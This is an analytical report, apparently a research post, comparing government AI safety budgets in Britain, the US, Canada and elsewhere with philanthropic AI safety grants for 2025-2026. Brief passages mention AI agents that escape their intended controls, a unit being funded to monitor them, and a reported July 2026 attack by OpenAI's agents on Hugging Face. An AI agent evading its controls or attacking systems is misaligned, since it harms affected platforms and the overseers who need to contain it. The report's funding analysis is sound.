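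The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's own bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A 16 June draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. That is $7 million less than the administration requested and a fifth of what Obernolte said the centre needs. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money, so appropriators could still give less.

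The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law, so a commerce secretary could no longer close it without Congress, though the provision would expire after five years. The secretary could hire up to 15 experts outside normal federal pay rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's. The Commerce Department would have to report CAISI's budget to Congress every year, which would fill many of the gaps in the table above.

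A broader House bill would give CAISI a larger sum, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper report *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026). Obernolte hopes to see the bill through the House before the new Congress meets on 3 January. It seems to be a version of a bipartisan plan reported in June. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) says that plan would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years.

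Its prospects are poor if the two parties no longer agree on the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was reworking that bill in November and might proceed without him. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so Republicans would lose much of what they wanted from the deal.

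Research groups that depend on philanthropic money have joined the campaign for a bigger public budget. FAR.AI, IFP and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, signed the April letter asking Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. These organisations evidently do not expect a larger CAISI to make their work unnecessary, and some might hope for contracts from it.

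Government testing could expand without increasing CAISI's budget. A bill that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced with a Republican colleague on 10 November would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but the NSA would review the models, and much of the cost could fall on intelligence budgets that the public can't see.

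## Other national institutes and public research programmes

Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, or about $7 million a year. That is less than a tenth of AISI's planned budget and below CAISI's $10 million ceiling. Other national institutes appear to be about as small, though few figures are available. Governments put larger sums into research programmes and, since October 2026, into two new British bodies, one for biosecurity and one for AI agents that escape control. However, much of this money would not count as AI safety funding under a strict definition that includes only work on the dangers of advanced AI itself.

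### Canada's C$50 million

The Canadian government included its AI safety institute in the April 2024 budget and launched it that November. Ministers described the institute's C$50 million as an "initial budget" (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024).

The institute is part of the federal innovation department. The Logic reported that the government would fund researchers through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which already ran the national AI strategy, so some of the new institute's money passes through an older organisation. The institute may spend a larger share of its budget on outside researchers than AISI does, though the split between research grants and its own testing is unclear. When The Logic's report appeared, officials had not decided which risks to test for or whether to test models before release.

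Canada's June 2026 AI strategy also includes C$50 million for the institute, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (2026). This is probably the 2024 commitment restated, since the amount is the same. If it is new money, the institute's total doubles to C$100 million, but its annual budget depends on how much the two funding periods overlap.

Safety is a small part of Canadian AI policy in either case. The same strategy includes C$130 million for turning AI research into commercial products. *Question Period Note*, a briefing from the innovation department (ISED), lists the institute's C$50 million alongside C$50 million over four years for workers whose jobs AI affects. The government also promised C$1 million to the UK AISI's Alignment Project, as BetaKit reported in *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, so adding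 up national budgets could count that money twice.

### Institutes inside other organisations

Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea placed its in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. As with AISI, a published budget for either country's institute might leave out costs that its host pays.

In 2022 Singapore put S$50 million into Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, which worked on privacy technology among other things. It made the centre its AI safety institute in 2024. Counting the whole S$50 million as AI safety spending would include research that began before the institute existed and had other aims.

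India's institute is a network of universities and other partners under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year national programme. The mission budgeted about 205 million rupees, or 0.2% of its total, for "safe and trusted AI", the part that includes the institute. Most of the mission's money was for computing, start-ups and new applications. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and committed A$29.9 million to it.

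The EU AI Office is much bigger, with more than 125 staff in 2025, but it also enforces the EU's AI law and promotes the use of AI in Europe. Only some of its staff work on the safety of the most capable models, and it buys some evaluations from outside organisations through tenders.

| Institute | Public money | Period | Dollars a year | Staff | New body or existing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
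| Canada | C$50m | Five years | About $7m | Unclear | New office, partly funding research through an older organisation |
| Japan | Unclear | – | Unclear | Unclear | New institute in an existing agency |
| South Korea | Unclear | – | Unclear | Unclear | New institute in a state laboratory |
| Singapore | S$50m | From 2022, end date unclear | About $8m if spread over five years | Unclear | Existing university centre with a new role |
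| Australia | A$29.9m | Unclear | About $5m if spread over four years | Unclear | New body |
| India | About 205m rupees for the wider programme area | Five years | About $0.5m | Unclear | New network of mostly existing organisations |
| EU AI Office | Unclear | – | Unclear | More than 125, across all duties | New office that is also a regulator |

Most of these figures date from around each institute's launch or earlier, and budgets may have changed since. Even if several have doubled, the four institutes with figures would together have well under AISI's planned $80 million a year. National institutes outside Britain and the United States are therefore unlikely to be a major source of income for independent safety groups, except perhaps those in their own countries.

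### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the British funder of high-risk research, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million. If ARIA spread the money evenly over four years, that would be about £15 million a year, a quarter of AISI's planned £60 million.

Almost all AI safety testing tries a system out to look for failures, and a system that passes may still fail in a situation nobody tried. Safeguarded AI aims for guarantees closer to those engineers have for a bridge. Researchers first build a mathematical model of the setting where the AI will work, such as an electricity network, and specify precisely which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI system then proposes a course of action and a proof that, according to the model, the risk of those outcomes stays below a set limit. A separate, much simpler program checks the proof. An action without a valid proof would not go ahead, so people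 would not have to trust the AI or even understand it.

The main objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the model. An electricity network can be modelled from known physical laws, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will respond to advice or software. The method may therefore work best for machinery and infrastructure and least well for the general-purpose assistants and agents that worry many safety researchers. Supporters can reply that AI could help write far more detailed models than people could write alone, and that reliable control of infrastructure would be valuable even if the method worked for nothing else.

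The programme mostly pays for mathematics, programming languages, proof tools and trial applications. Few philanthropic AI safety grants fund this kind of work on such a scale, and a company focused on its next product has little reason to pay for it. Nearly all of the programme's work would count as AI safety even under a strict definition.

The programme's annual spending is hard to track because DSIT publishes a single planned figure for the whole of ARIA, £1.22 billion for the four years to March 2030. DSIT says it will look for chances to increase this. Growth in ARIA's budget is not evidence that safety funding is growing, because the agency can spend the extra money in any field.

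### Research councils, Brussels and the Pentagon

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) expects to invest £38.6 billion over the same four years. Its AI strategy accounts for £1.6 billion, or about £400 million a year, according to DSIT. The strategy covers AI of every kind, and the share for safety is unclear. If it were 15%, UKRI's annual safety spending would match AISI's planned budget of £60 million.

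Two new laboratories funded under the strategy show why the share is hard to estimate. They aim to make AI cheaper, more reliable and easier to use, and each has £2 million to recruit at least ten doctoral students. Research on reliability can make powerful systems safer, but lower costs mainly help spread the technology. The doctoral places may matter more to the field in the long run than their cost suggests, because safety groups recruit from the same pool of graduates.

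The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, has a similar problem. It funds groups of universities and companies to research "trustworthy AI", which includes robustness, transparency, fairness and privacy. A strict count of AI safety funding would include some of the robustness and transparency projects and exclude most of the rest. Britain also contributes to Horizon Europe. DSIT plans to spend about £2.1 billion on EU programmes in 2026/27, including the Copernicus satellite programme. Some of this money may return to British universities as European grants for AI safety research.

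In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded related work for years. Its GARD programme developed defences against inputs designed to fool AI, such as an altered image that makes a system misidentify an object. AI Quantified funds research into mathematical ways to establish what a system can do and when it will fail. SABER pays specialists to attack military AI systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

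DARPA's total spending on this work is unclear, and would be a poor measure of safety spending anyway. The Pentagon mainly wants weapons and other equipment to work under attack, while AI safety researchers also worry about a system that works well but pursues the wrong goal. The methods overlap, particularly in AI Quantified, so excluding all defence research would understate the public contribution. But a military programme may restrict who can take part and what they can publish, which makes it a poor substitute for philanthropic grants.

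### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's October 2026 Budget put more money into other AI security measures than into AISI. The largest is a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to HM Treasury, £100 million of this will pay for an AI Biosecurity Lab, and £65 million will go towards improving the monitoring of biological threats and developing medical countermeasures. The Treasury does not say over what period the government will spend either sum. If it spreads the lab's money over three years, the lab will receive about £33 million a year.

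The lab will begin by using AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government plans in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Its wider mission includes threats that AI makes worse, such as a model that helps someone produce a pathogen. All of this could reasonably be called AI safety, since a country that can contain an epidemic quickly has less to fear from such a model. But the same vaccines would be just as useful against a natural outbreak, so a strict definition would include research on how AI changes biological risks and exclude most of the lab's early work.

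OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million in support, worth about $268 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in support, including credits, model access and technical support.

This support is in kind, so it should not be added to the government's £100 million to give a £300 million budget. The lab can't use credits to pay a biologist or buy equipment. The credits also cost the companies less than their face value if the normal price of using a model includes a profit. The lab may struggle to use them all, because every experiment a model suggests still needs people and equipment. The credits also tie a public project to two companies whose products are part of the risk it is meant to study.

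Unlike AISI, the lab will be an independent nonprofit. The government intends it to receive philanthropic as well as public money, but did not name any philanthropic backers when it announced the lab. In the United States, Congress would have to create a foundation before donors could support CAISI in a similar way. If donors contribute to the lab, their money could add to total biosecurity funding, or it could come from grants they would otherwise have made to independent biosecurity groups. In the second case, a state project would be competing for donors' money, whereas the usual worry about crowding out is that state funding replaces it.

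### The National Agentic Security Unit

The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the unit will develop ways to monitor agents that operate outside their intended controls and to respond to incidents.

Most of this belongs in even a strict count of AI safety spending, because control researchers try to prevent agents from getting around their controls. But some of the unit's work will probably look more like ordinary cyber defence, such as finding out which computers an agent reached and cutting off its access.

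It is unclear who will run the unit. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would together develop ways to contain such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If AISI runs the unit, the unit's £40 million could raise AISI's extra money from the Budget from £120 million to £160 million. If the cyber centre runs it, that money could easily be counted in a cybersecurity total and not shown separately.

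### How much of the Budget's security money is for AI safety

techUK puts the Budget's AI security measures at more than £415 million. Its list leaves out the agentic unit and £24 million for cybersecurity in hospitals, schools and other public services. With those included, the total is £479 million.

| Measure | Government money | Within a strict definition of AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Yes |
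| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Mostly |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | A small part at first |
| Biological monitoring and medical countermeasures | £65m | No |
| Cyber defences | £154m | Very little |

The cyber money includes £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. Both may protect Britain from attacks by AI systems, but they would also protect it from human hackers, and neither is designed to make AI models safer.

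A strict count would therefore include about £160 million, a third of the total. Including the whole Biosecurity Lab would raise the figure to £260 million. The comparison with philanthropy would then be misleading unless the philanthropic total also included donors' biosecurity grants, which Coefficient Giving treats as a separate area from AI.

The government may also fund some safety work outside the security measures. The Treasury first announced £60 million for a procurement scheme that buys new technology for health and social care and for AI security, assurance and safe adoption. techUK's later breakdown gives £80 million, which is consistent with the £140 million that Professional Security reported for the wider Sovereign AI programme. The share for AI assurance, meaning independent checks that a system works as claimed, is unclear. techUK also says the government's plan for developing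 independent assurance has no dedicated funding. Firms and nonprofits that want to check AI systems can bid for contracts under the scheme, but they will compete with suppliers of health technology.

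## How much philanthropists give to AI safety

Philanthropists committed about $500 million to AI safety in 2025 and will probably commit about $1.75 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the money in each year. The 2025 total is fairly reliable, but a third of the 2026 total consists of estimates for two funders, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation. Most of these sums are commitments, often for several years, and some of the money appears in more than one funder's total.

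### Coefficient Giving's figures

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion to the same three areas by the end of the year.

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. That month can't be typical, since the other 11 months will average about $59 million if the year's total comes to $1 billion. A few very large grants can raise a single month's total this much, and Coefficient Giving's recent awards to Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Resolution, a new alignment organisation, total almost $300 million.

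Funding for technical research grew fastest in 2025. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If those sums are part of the larger totals, technical research went from 27% of the money to 45%, while security and fieldbuilding together grew from about $122 million to $194 million. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, explained that more capable models had made it easier to run useful safety experiments. By then the field had enough promising research directions but lacked money and people.

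Fieldbuilding grants usually start small. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff at the time. MATS now has a few dozen staff and trains around 100 people in each cohort.

The forecast for 2026 rose quickly. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically, because his staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. By May, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The September forecast of over $1 billion is therefore somewhat uncertain, though giving is unlikely to fall far short of it in a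 year with one $352 million month.

Donors also commit money before they pay it. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, which leaves roughly $800 million from Tuna and Moskovitz. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the couple's donations at more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. The two figures may cover different 12-month periods, but part of the gap is probably money that Coefficient Giving had promised and the couple had not yet paid.

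### Whether the totals include AI policy

Coefficient Giving's totals probably exclude AI policy grants. It names technical safety, security and fieldbuilding when it gives the totals, and it has a separate team for AI policy in Washington, which Caleb Watney was recently hired to lead. It also ran an open call for governance projects, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

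The size of the policy grants is unclear. A rough count of the AI grants on Coefficient Giving's website comes to about $400 million for 2025, about $50 million more than its own total for the three areas. Policy grants might explain the difference, but the count leaves out unpublished grants and may include some that Coefficient Giving would classify differently. The May forecast may also have included policy grants, because it covered AI grantmaking in general.

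The totals below exclude policy grants, so they probably understate what Coefficient Giving spends on AI safety, which includes governance research. Adding $50 million for these grants would raise the 2025 total for all funders by about a tenth.

Biosecurity is separate from AI safety. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026.

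### The other funders

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis for the figures | EA-linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | Over $1bn (forecast) | Its own totals, probably without AI policy | Yes |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60m | About $350m (estimate) | A staff member's figure for 2025, and growth in the first half of 2026 doubled | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Under $1m | About $250m (estimate) | Tax filing for 2025, and first grants and overall budget for 2026 | Doubtful |
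| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30m (estimate) | Up to $100m (plan) | Its planned giving for 2026, which includes other causes | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35m | $20m to $40m (plan) | Its own announcement for 2026 | Doubtful |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | About $20m (estimate) | Announced size of its safety programme for 2025 | No |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $10m (estimate) | Unclear | Average raised per year | Doubtful |
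| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3m (rough estimate) | Unclear | No recent report on payments | Yes |

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, designing their giving strategies and recommending grants for them to fund. It also runs its own funds, including the Frontier AI Fund. A staff member said that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. A running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, an increase of $177 million in six months. Doubling that increase gives the table's figure of about $350 million. This is the least reliable of the large figures, because a few big gifts in the spring could account for most of the increase and might not recur in the autumn.

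Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, said in a job advertisement that it planned to donate $100 million in 2026. That figure is an upper limit on its planned AI safety funding, because the nonprofit also supports animal welfare and democracy, and its AI grants include work on the welfare of AI systems, which most definitions of AI safety exclude.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is losing its place as the second-largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its giving has stayed about the same while others' has grown, and in 2026 Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation will probably each give more than it does. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches, as well as research.

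Schmidt Sciences made 27 grants from a $10 million safety programme in 2025, mostly to academics. The table excludes its other AI grants, which are larger but aim mainly to make AI more useful or speed up its development. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, has raised about $30 million in three years but does not publish how much it has paid out. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give considerably more than $3 million a year and is now reorganising.

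It isn't possible to calculate a comparable total for 2024 because several of these funders have no figure for that year. Coefficient Giving and Longview together directed at most about $200 million.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025, it held shares and rights to shares in the company worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about eight times the combined wealth of Moskovitz and Good Ventures.

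It spent very little on AI safety before 2026. Observer reported that it paid out about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since closed and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, but $40.5 million of that went to 208 community nonprofits, leaving about $500,000 for everything else.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to grant $1 billion over the next year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). By December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion is not a measure of AI safety funding, so it does not show that the foundation caught up with Coefficient Giving in a single year.

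Most of the money is for other purposes. The foundation's announcements in 2026 include:

- $100 million for research on diseases, the first grants that Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, dated to April
- $250 million to help workers and economies adapt to AI, according to a Russian report, The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*
- more than $125 million for health data, as announced by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*
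- $50 million for community nonprofits, under OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)

These total at least $525 million. If all of it counts towards the $1 billion, at most $475 million remains for AI safety and anything the foundation has not announced.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety grants come under a programme called AI resilience, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the first grants totalled more than $130 million and covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026). A full-year total of $250 million is plausible, at about twice the first grants and a quarter of the foundation's overall budget, but the actual total could easily be much higher or lower.

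The figure for AI resilience, even if accurate, would overstate the foundation's AI safety giving. Model safety, which aims to strengthen human control over AI models, fits even a strict definition of AI safety, but research on how chatbots affect teenagers and most biosecurity work do not. If the four areas received equal shares of $250 million, model safety would get about $60 million. That would still be more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives, though the foundation gave the field almost nothing the year before.

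Taking the foundation's money could also compromise a grantee's independence. Nearly all of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, so a grantee that found a serious fault in OpenAI's models could reduce the value of its funder's assets. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, relies on Coefficient Giving instead (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The foundation's board could protect grantees that criticize OpenAI, for example by letting outsiders choose grantees or by guaranteeing their funding for several years. Without such protection, its grants suit technical work that OpenAI would welcome better than they suit scrutiny of the company.

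### How the money reaches grantees

Coefficient Giving makes direct grants in response to proposals, many of which come through open calls, and renews grants to organisations it already supports. Its staff also recruit founders for organisations that they think should exist. Recruiting founders takes much more staff time per dollar, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls in 2026 to make room for it. In September it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people who want to found ambitious AI safety projects.

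Coefficient Giving now makes larger grants and decides on them faster. Most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI and biosecurity, date from 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because they expect a wave of new donations that only larger, better-established organisations could use well. Organisations need time to hire and expand, so a dollar today should do more good than a dollar in two years.

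Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years, an average of more than $35 million a year, for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. The $36 million in the headline of Stan's article may be one year of that money or a separate, earlier grant. Either way, Redwood will receive over three times as much a year as Congress allowed CAISI in fiscal 2026.

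Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and runs benchmarks, is to receive $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. This is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, which averaged less than $8.5 million a year. The annual rate is now more than 2.6 times what it was, in line with Epoch's plan to roughly triple its capacity. If grants were counted in full in the year they were approved, these two organisations would account for $138 million that year, although they would receive only about $58 million a year.

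The Survival and Flourishing Fund works in rounds. It hires temporary advisers, called recommenders, who spend a month or two reviewing applications. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi, a blogger who has been a recommender three times, wrote that he relied heavily on rules of thumb because he didn't have time to investigate every promising application. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 many good ones had outgrown what the fund could support. Applications for the 2026 rounds closed between April and July, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations between September and November, so a small group could run out of money while waiting.

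A new fund, Lightcone Commons, is trying to speed up the same process by running four rounds a year and making decisions about two months after each deadline. It expects to distribute about $20 million in 2026. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund all contribute to it, so adding it to the table would count much of that money twice.

Pooled funds matter most to individuals and very small projects. A researcher who wants three months to test an idea is much more likely to get money from one than from a foundation that hopes to spend $1 billion. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants range from $5,000 to $200,000, so its largest are about the size of the smallest that Coefficient Giving typically makes for governance work. Manifund, an online platform, made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, an average of about $26,000. It gives budgets to regrantors, who choose recipients on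 their own, and it can pay within days.

### Money that donors have not yet given

Philanthropic totals can understate how much donors are willing to give. Coefficient Giving says it has too few grantmakers to spend all the money available, and that with one fewer hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. It expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

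A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* doubted that grantmakers are the bottleneck. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions with temporary staff. He argued that Coefficient Giving could copy this approach if it works, and that the fund may be doing harm if it doesn't.

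The post's author replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want money from other funders, which is scarcer, so that they depend less on Coefficient Giving. Others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Others are waiting for a grantmaker to look at their plans. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund almost always responds to applications, while his own staff increasingly create new projects, which takes longer.

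This is a reasonable defence of hiring more grantmakers, but it only partly answers the objection. A shortage of staff explains why new organisations are slow to appear, but it is a weaker excuse for making proven grantees wait, since Coefficient Giving could temporarily increase their funding with little investigation and review them later. The faster approvals of 2026 suggest that Coefficient Giving partly agrees.

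Other funders are short of staff too. Rough counts from mid-2026 suggest that the OpenAI Foundation had about two people working on AI safety grants, compared with about 70 at Coefficient Giving. Two people cannot examine hundreds of small proposals, so the foundation is likely to favour large grants to well-known institutions until it hires more people.

### Totals with and without the doubtful cases

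Coefficient Giving is clearly EA-linked under the definition used here, whatever label its donors prefer. So is the Long-Term Future Fund, which began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The people who founded and run Longview and Macroscopic also come largely from the EA movement. Schmidt Sciences is not EA-linked under this definition.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably counts as an effective altruist funder, though the case is less clear. It supports many of the same organisations as Coefficient Giving, and Tallinn has long supported causes that effective altruists favour. However, its recommenders come from a wider circle, including people who share the movement's worries about AI but not its approach to charity. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is harder to classify because its founder, JueYan Zhang, came from the investment firm BlackRock and its money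 comes from several donors.

The OpenAI Foundation has some links to effective altruism. Its head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, came from Coefficient Giving, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. But a few appointments do not mean that the foundation's staff or advisers come mainly from effective altruism, and an OpenAI co-founder leads its safety programme. The foundation is best treated as outside the EA-linked group unless its leadership changes further.

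| Funders included | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly EA-linked | $444m | $1.45bn |
| With the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $489m | $1.49bn |
| With the OpenAI Foundation as well | $489m | $1.74bn |
| All eight funders | $499m | $1.76bn |

The 2026 column uses $1 billion for Coefficient Giving, the middle of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's range, all of Macroscopic's $100 million, and 2025 figures for the two funds with no 2026 estimate. A more cautious total, counting only $60 million from the OpenAI Foundation and no money directed by Longview after June, would be about $1.4 billion, still almost three times the 2025 total.

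In 2025 the doubtful cases hardly mattered, since clearly EA-linked funders provided 89% of the money. In 2026 their share falls to about 82%, almost entirely because of the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving's own share falls from 70% to 57% even as its commitments nearly triple. Grantees therefore have somewhat more choice of funder than they did a year ago, though mostly among funders with similar views. That may continue if Anthropic's co-founders keep their promise to give away 80% of their wealth, because many people at the company have ties to effective altruism, as described in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

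## Making public and philanthropic figures comparable

Coefficient Giving committed about four dollars to AI safety for every dollar in AISI's budget in 2025, and it will commit about 12 for every dollar in 2026. These ratios exaggerate the difference in annual spending because they compare a one-year budget with grants that often run for several years. Coefficient Giving probably paid out about three times AISI's budget in 2025 and will probably pay out six to eight times that year's budget in 2026, though both estimates depend on a guess about how long its grants last.

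### Budgets, promises and payments

Departments often spend less than they budget. DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024/25, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025), equal to about 5% of the £15.5 billion in its accounts for the following year. A small team that is still hiring can underspend by a much larger share. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another government unit, spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024/25, which DSIT blamed mainly on recruitment delays, according to Fudzilla's *Government unit underspends half its budget chasing scarce talent* (2025), which cited the Financial Times.

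If AISI had underspent its £66 million budget for 2025/26 by 5%, it would have spent about £63 million, which hardly changes the comparison. If it had underspent at the incubator's rate, it would have spent about £28 million, and Coefficient Giving's commitments would have been more than nine times AISI's spending instead of four times. An underspend that large is unlikely, because DSIT raised AISI's budget during the year.

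Coefficient Giving's totals have the opposite problem, because they count commitments, some of which will be paid in later years. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, announced without saying how many years it covers. If the grant is paid evenly over four years, the total for 2026 includes $120 million that Resolution will receive after the first year. If a third of the grant also depended on Resolution meeting its targets, about $53 million might never be paid.

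Governments make multi-year promises too, but analysts usually count them one year at a time. In 2025 British ministers promised AISI £66 million for one financial year and £240 million for the four years after that. A foundation would count the full £306 million, or about $410 million, which is somewhat more than Coefficient Giving's $351 million. If only the first year counts, Coefficient Giving's total is about four times AISI's.

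The British government's promise of £240 million for AISI is probably less firm than a signed grant. The National Audit Office reported that DSIT had £21.7 billion in long-term contracts that it could not cancel, equal to 34% of its allocation from 2025/26 to 2028/29. If contracts covered the same share of AISI's money, they would protect about £82 million from a change of plan.

### Different years and currencies

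Coefficient Giving appears to report by calendar year, so comparing its figures with British and American budgets for "2026" could involve three different 12-month periods that overlap only from April to September.

The difference in reporting periods matters because philanthropic giving is growing so fast. AISI's 2025/26 budget covered April 2025 to March 2026. Coefficient Giving's commitments for the same months come to an estimated $440 million, which raises the ratio to AISI's budget from four to five. This estimate combines $263 million, which is three-quarters of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total, with $177 million for the first three months of 2026. The 2026 figure is based on the roughly $59 million a month that Coefficient Giving is on course to commit that year, excluding an exceptional August. The estimate also assumes that Coefficient Giving made its 2025 grants evenly through the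 year, which it may not have done.

Exchange rates make less difference. Hürriyet Daily News used a rate of about $1.34 to the pound in October 2026. Open Philanthropy used about $1.23 in January 2025, when it converted a grant of £845,790 to $1,037,061, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. AISI's £66 million is worth $88 million at the later rate and $81 million at the earlier one, so the choice of rate moves the ratio only between 4.0 and 4.3. The comparisons below use $1.34 for every year, because otherwise a rise in the pound would look like an increase in British spending.

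### Missing grants and double counting

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does not publish every grant. It published almost all of them but withheld some for reasons that included safety, according to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*. Others appeared late because of a backlog or at the grantee's request. Its public database also generally left out money that it advised other donors to give. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024 across all causes, according to its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*.

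Outside counts of philanthropic grants can be much too low. In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* found $28 million of technical safety grants in Open Philanthropy's database for the year so far. At that pace, the total for the year would have been about $34 million, but Open Philanthropy later reported about $50 million. Late publication and faster grantmaking at the end of the year may explain the gap.

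The incomplete count also exaggerated a fall in funding. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* projected that grants for everything except evaluations would drop 83%, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $10.8 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on benchmarks for AI agents, which leaves about $25 million of its $50 million for other technical work. These figures put the fall closer to 60%, though the two sources may not have classified every grant the same way.

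Public budgets may also omit any AI testing that intelligence agencies pay for. Nobody outside the agencies can reliably estimate this spending, so any public total is a minimum in that respect.

Regranting causes double counting, but the effect is small. Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants in 2026, expect to give about $30 million between them that year. At least some of that money comes from larger funders. Adding all $30 million to the estimated philanthropic total of $1.76 billion would inflate it by less than 2%.

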